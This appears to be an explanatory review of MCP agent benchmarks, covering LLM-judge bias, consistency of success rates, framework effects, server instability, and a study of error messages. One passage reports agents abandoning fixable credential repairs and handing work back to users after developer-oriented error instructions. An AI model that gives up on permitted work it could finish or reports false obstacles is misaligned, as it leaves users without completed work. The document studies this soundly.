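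In a direct comparison, the judge's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.14. The paper doesn't give the scale. If it is the leaderboard's 0-to-1 scale, the gap is larger than GPT-5's 0.091 lead over Claude Sonnet 4 on the judged qualities. Averaging over 104 tasks would largely cancel out random errors, but not a consistent bias toward one kind of answer.

Another test measured how much judges disagree. Three OpenAI models graded task completion on the 50 tasks, and Wang and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the three scores by their mean. The result averaged 15.1%, or about 0.9 points on a task with a mean score of 6. Without shuffling and averaging, it was 16.8%, so most of the disagreement comes from something other than the order of the rubric.

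The 50 tasks are also a poor match for the benchmark. They came from two servers, WebSearch and Time. WebSearch is not among the 28 servers in MCP-Bench, and the benchmark's time server comes from a different code repository. A judge that can grade a web search or a time zone question may do worse on a biomedical request that draws on 21 tools.

### An OpenAI model as author and judge

OpenAI models took the top three places on MCP-Bench, where OpenAI's o4-mini produced both the tasks and the grades. They may simply have been the best, but o4-mini might also write tasks that suit related models or give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

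Wang and colleagues respond that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people about as well as o4-mini did when each acted as judge. They chose o4-mini because it cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $15.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.

This is useful evidence that o4-mini is a competent judge, but it doesn't show whether o4-mini favours OpenAI agents over those from other companies, because all the agents in that experiment were OpenAI models. A better test would have o4-mini and Claude grade the same runs by agents from several companies, then check whether the ranking changes.

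The response also doesn't address how the tasks were written. The judge relies on the detailed task and the tool-chain analysis that o4-mini generated, so a different judge would still grade agents against the solution implied by o4-mini's output.

Another benchmark, *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), offers some reassurance about whether models do better on tasks written by their own family. It had models from several families write tasks, then compared each model's results on its own family's tasks and on the rest. The average advantage was only 0.5 percentage points, but a few models were far from that average. GLM-5.1, for example, solved 71.9% of the tasks its own family wrote and 46.4% of the others. Removing each model's own-family tasks moved GLM-5.1 from second place to third and otherwise hardly changed the ranking.

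That result makes a large authorship effect in MCP-Bench less likely, but the risk is higher there because a single model wrote everything. Kamiński and colleagues scored their agents with fixed rules, so their study provides no evidence on whether o4-mini favours OpenAI models when judging.

### Can the judge tell whether an answer is right?

*MCP-Universe* rejects LLM judges on the grounds that they have static knowledge, have style biases and hallucinate. The objection about static knowledge is weaker against MCP-Bench, because its judge sees a summary of the agent's tool calls. If an agent looks up today's price for a cryptocurrency, the summary can include that price, so the judge can check the answer without already knowing it.

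But the summary covers only what the agent found. The melanoma request asks for the five most influential papers of the past year. An agent could run one search, cite five real papers and score well for grounding, even if it missed a more influential one. MCP-Universe's dynamic evaluators avoid this problem, but only for questions with a definite answer. The judge also works from a shortened record, which could easily omit an important detail when an average GPT-5 run has 79 calls.

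The concern about style is harder to dismiss. *MCP-Atlas* also criticises MCP-Bench for this, arguing that a judge that grades an answer as a whole may treat a long answer differently from a short, correct one. MCP-Atlas still uses a model to help with grading, but the model checks one factual claim at a time. A similar check would suit parts of the melanoma task, such as whether a trial is still recruiting, but would help less with grading the explanation of how tumours become resistant.

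### Scores from later papers

Researchers must use o4-mini as the judge to reproduce the leaderboard, but not all later papers use it. For example, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) used three judges built on GPT-4o and ran only the single-server tasks.

Other reruns produced much lower scores than the original. *SPIN* (2026), which tests a planning method, ran a GPT-OSS model on 18 two-server tasks. The model scored 2.39 out of 10 for task completion without the method and 3.80 with it. In the original results, the two GPT-OSS models scored the equivalent of 5.8 and 6.4 out of 10 for task fulfilment on multi-server tasks.

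*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) gives Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of Kimi K2, 4.38 out of 10 for task fulfilment. Kimi K2 scored the equivalent of 5.02 on the original leaderboard. The newer model's score fell to 3.62 when it had to load its tools step by step instead of having them all from the start.

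## Do the scores show that agents are unreliable in real use?

GPT-5 failed 130 of the 231 tasks in MCP-Universe, but many of them are not typical business tasks. Soon after the benchmark's release in August 2025, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that the models had difficulty completing more than half of the tasks that businesses typically perform.

The Salesforce team threw out tasks that models found easy, but VentureBeat also reported that the researchers chose kinds of tasks they thought models could easily complete. Anyone relying on the article would mistake the 44% score for a poor result on easy tasks.

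Some of the tasks are unlike ordinary office work. In one, the agent has to identify a blog from clues such as the month its writers explained why they prefer pencil and paper to a computer. In another, it has to plan two routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco for a couple who want to pass through exactly three cities and visit friends in Coalinga. Office agents also need to search for and combine evidence, but *MCP-Universe* offers no data on how well success at these tasks predicts success at work.

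Junnan Li of Salesforce, who helped make MCP-Universe, told VentureBeat that companies should not build agents around a single model. He recommended a platform that combines data context, better reasoning and guardrails. Salesforce has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a platform for building agents. MCP-Universe did not test that platform.

### Average success and consistency

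Someone who relies on an agent wants it to get the same job right every time. An average success rate cannot show whether it does. If an agent has a probability $p_i$ of solving task $i$, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{average success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{success } k \text{ times in a row} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

GPT-5's 43.7% could describe two very different agents:

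- The first always solves the same 101 tasks and always fails the rest. Its chance of solving a randomly chosen task three times in a row is still 43.7%.
- The second has a 43.7% chance on every task. Its chance of three successes in a row is $0.437^3$, or about 8%.

A user could learn which jobs to give the first agent, but would have to check everything the second one did. With three tries at any given task, the second agent would get it right at least once 82% of the time, but that helps only if the user can recognise the right answer.

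Neither benchmark's results show which description is more accurate. MCP-Universe gives one success rate per model and framework and reports no repeated runs. MCP-Bench grades each task five times, but all five grades are for the same agent run.

Wu and colleagues ran each of MCPMark's 127 tasks four times. GPT-5 succeeded in 52.56% of its attempts, but solved only 33.86% of the tasks all four times. If an agent with the same average success rate had been perfectly consistent on each task, it would have scored 52.56% on both measures. If it had instead had an equal chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 8% of them all four times. GPT-5 was therefore reliable on about a third of the tasks and inconsistent on many others. These proportions could differ on MCP-Universe, which has different tasks.

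### What a failed run costs

Neither headline score measures how much damage a failed run does. In one MCP-Universe task, the agent must copy whichever of two GitHub projects has fewer open issues and add a link to its README. The agent fails whether it copies the wrong project or changes nothing and admits that it could not finish, though the user would much prefer the second outcome.

MCP-Bench has a similar gap. A call that changes the wrong thing can still count towards the benchmark's execution success rate. The judge may lower the agent's grade for such a mistake, but no part of the overall score measures harm.

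The user also cannot step in during either test. MCP-Universe's ReAct prompt allows only a tool call or a final answer, so the agent cannot ask for clarification. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MCP-Bench gives the agent a single request with no follow-up.

Real users can answer questions, and a good agent should know when to ask. HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice missing information and ask about it. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, lists a score of 79.67 for the leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, and 65.32 for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model.

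### How much depends on the agent framework

The Salesforce team ran several models in more than one framework. With native function calls, a model uses its built-in tool-calling format and can make several calls in one step. Cursor is a commercial coding agent, and the OpenAI Agent SDK is a software kit for building agents.

| Model | Framework | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ReAct | 101 | 43.72% |
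| GPT-5 | Native function calls | 97 | 41.99% |
| o3 | ReAct | 61 | 26.41% |
| o3 | OpenAI Agent SDK | 73 | 31.60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ReAct | 68 | 29.44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Native function calls | 76 | 32.90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cursor | 61 | 26.41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI Agent SDK | 26 | 11.26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Native function calls | 59 | 25.54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HarmonyReAct | 72 | 31.17% |

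The results don't support the broad claim in the paper's abstract that enterprise-level agents like Cursor cannot do better than standard ReAct. With o3, the OpenAI Agent SDK solved 12 more tasks than ReAct, eight of them in financial analysis, though a lead of that size could be partly luck.

Cursor solved fewer tasks than ReAct overall because of web searching, where it solved four and ReAct solved twelve. The Salesforce team suggests that Cursor may have done badly there because it relied on its own internal tools instead of the benchmark's servers. In the other five domains combined, Cursor solved 57 tasks and ReAct 56.

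The two runs may not have used the same settings either. The *MCP-Universe* leaderboard lists Cursor with Claude's thinking mode, but the ReAct run in the table did not use that mode. In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it acts. ReAct with thinking solved 70 tasks, including 57 outside web searching, as many as Cursor.

The choice of framework can change a model's score substantially. The Salesforce team found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, could not follow the ordinary ReAct prompt, so they ran it with the OpenAI Agent SDK for their main results. It solved 26 tasks with the SDK and 72 with HarmonyReAct, a version of ReAct adapted to the model's own message format. That difference of 20 percentage points is larger than GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 in ReAct.

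This is an extreme case, and GPT-5's score hardly changed between its two frameworks. But the best framework depends on the model, since the same SDK raised o3's score and gave GPT-OSS-120B its lowest. A company that rejected GPT-OSS-120B because of its 11% score would have been rejecting it for a poor match between model and framework.

### Error messages written for people

Servers can also cause failures. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes real cases of missing credentials and expired access tokens, including failed requests to servers in a code repository run by Amazon's cloud division. The outcome then depends partly on the instructions the agent receives in the error message.

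In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) first surveyed the source code of 150 popular MCP servers. Of 3,001 error messages, 949 included instructions for what the caller should do next, and about half of those instructions depended on information the server could not have, such as whether the caller had a terminal. For credential errors, 62 of 67 instructions were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page, which a developer can do but an agent limited to MCP tools cannot. AI agents classified the messages, so the counts may contain some errors.

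The survey does not show how agents respond, so Xu and Wu also ran an experiment. It used tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), whose tools run in a controlled environment:

1. They replayed a task up to a chosen tool call, made that call fail, and saved the state.
2. They returned one of six error texts. Some gave only the cause, while others added a correct or incorrect instruction.
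3. The agent continued from the saved state until it ended its turn or had made eight tool calls.
4. A program checked whether the final state matched the state after a correct run.

They did this for 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven types of failure. Five OpenAI models each attempted every combination of scenario and text three times, for 15,120 runs in total.

In the expired-credential scenarios, the agent had logged in earlier in the conversation and still had the login tool and credentials. It could recover by logging in again and repeating the failed call.

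| Error text | GPT-5.5 recovered | GPT-6 Astra recovered | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 76% | 75% | 82% |
| Cause and a terminal command | 58% | 6% | 45% |
| Cause and the name of the login tool | 85% | 75% | 84% |
| Terminal command removed by a filter | 86% | 75% | 82% |

Naming the login tool worked only slightly better than giving the cause alone. The main problem was the terminal command, which led many agents to give up on a repair they could have made. The filter was a small model that used a one-sentence description of the problem and a short set of instructions to delete the advice before the agent saw it.

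The command lowered GPT-5.5's score by 18 percentage points and GPT-6 Astra's by 69. In 48 of its 68 failed runs, Astra ended by leaving the repair to the user, for example by asking them to sign in again. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more literally and hand work back sooner. Their results fit that explanation, but all five models came from OpenAI, so the title's claim about the most capable agents needs testing on other companies' models.

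Asking the user to sign in is not always a bad outcome, since some users would rather sign in themselves than have an agent reuse their password. The experiment counts this request as a failure, the same as when an agent stops because it is confused. In a long overnight job, though, either one would leave the work unfinished.

The gap between error messages was even wider for rate limits, which restrict how often a caller may use a service. Agents recovered in 6% of runs after the message "Wait before retrying," and in 88% when the message named the call to repeat. They recovered in 59% after the uninformative message "Operation failed," apparently because more of them tried again. But the simulated service accepted an immediate second call, which a real one might have rejected.

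The wording of the error message hardly mattered when the agent could see the mistake in its own call, such as a missing field or a wrong unit. This suggests that better error messages would help little when an agent chose the wrong tool or format, but could help a lot with server-side problems.

Xu and Wu's remedy is also limited in where it can be applied. Servers offered a tool that could make the repair in only 12 of the surveyed credential cases, which came from five servers. Most of the other servers would have to add such a tool before they could name it in their error messages.

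The experiment used neither MCP-Universe nor MCP-Bench, so it cannot show how many of GPT-5's failures in 2025 came from poor error messages. Such failures could not have been very common on MCP-Bench, where fewer than 1% of GPT-5's calls failed. But a single failed login can block an entire task while barely changing the percentage of calls that fail.

### Repeating a test on live servers

A later run on either benchmark may involve different data, different tools or both. MCP-Universe's dynamic evaluators keep the correct answer current, but the task's difficulty can still change. Finding the cheapest flight is easier on a day with two direct flights than on a day with ten. The price could also change between the agent's search and the grading, and a correct answer would then be marked wrong.

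The evaluators also depend on the servers. The evaluator that checks stops on a driving route relies on the Google Maps server's output being in a particular format. The paper's link to that server leads to the MCP project's archive of old servers, so users may have to fix the server themselves if Google changes its service.

In MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues pin every server to a fixed commit, an exact saved version of its code, so that the tools and schemas don't change within a release of the benchmark. They also chose outside services from large providers such as Google, Reddit and NASA, whose interfaces they expect to stay stable.

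Pinning the server code does not freeze the data the servers return. A search for the past year's most influential melanoma papers will return different papers in 2027. The judge checks the answer against the results the agent received, so new papers do not make the grading out of date, but they may make the task easier or harder.

Scores can depend on how researchers run the test, even with the same code and data. Wang and colleagues report that the servers' rate limits were high enough to test one model at a time. Someone who tested several at once might exceed those limits and blame the models for the failed calls.

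Pinned servers also become less typical as the technology changes. In July 2026, a major release made the protocol stateless, meaning each request carries all the information needed to process it. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that this lets any available copy of a server handle the next request. A rerun with server code from 2025 would be easier to compare with the original scores but would test agents on older software.

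Servers on the open internet are much less stable than either benchmark's. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study, found 464 live MCP servers in a July 2026 scan, and 193 of them (41.6%) were missing from the next scan three days later. Some may have been offline only briefly, and many were probably not important services. Still, an agent that depends on servers like these could fail at a job it did correctly three days earlier.

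### Scores from 2026

The MCP-Universe leaderboard of November 2025 includes a few models newer than those in the paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 35.06% of the tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking solved 26.41%, both with native function calls. Neither the leaderboard nor the main results of the two papers include models from 2026, so they give no scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon. Results on other benchmarks can't substitute for the missing scores because the tasks and rules differ.

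Later benchmarks do have results for 2026:

| Benchmark | Date of result | Type of task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, original rules | February 2026 | Requests that need 3–6 tool calls, mostly across several servers | 62.3% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| MCP-Atlas, revised rules | June 2026 | The same | 83.6% |
| HANDBOOK.md | Late 2026 | Work governed by company policies, in five business domains | 52.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

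Better models don't account for all of the rise in *MCP-Atlas* scores. According to Scale Labs, in April 2026 Scale upgraded the judge and began retrying calls that failed because of temporary tool errors. It also replaced the limit of 20 turns per task with a limit of 100 tool calls, then rescored every model on the leaderboard. The new limit gives agents more room to finish, and the retries remove some failures caused by the servers.

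Those retries make the test a better measure of the model but a less direct measure of what a user would experience, unless the user's own framework also retries failed calls. The best agent scored 83.6%, so it still failed about one in six tasks, even though most of these tasks were much shorter than MCP-Bench's, on which GPT-5 averaged 79 calls per task.

HANDBOOK.md, from the data company Surge AI, is closer to office work than most of MCP-Universe. Agents have to follow long company policies while using internal tools and outside MCP servers. Even strong models from 2026 had trouble with it, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 47.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 36.6%. Because an agent can use every tool correctly and still break a policy, these scores are a poor guide to tool use alone. They are more useful to a company deciding whether to let an agent work under its rules without supervision.
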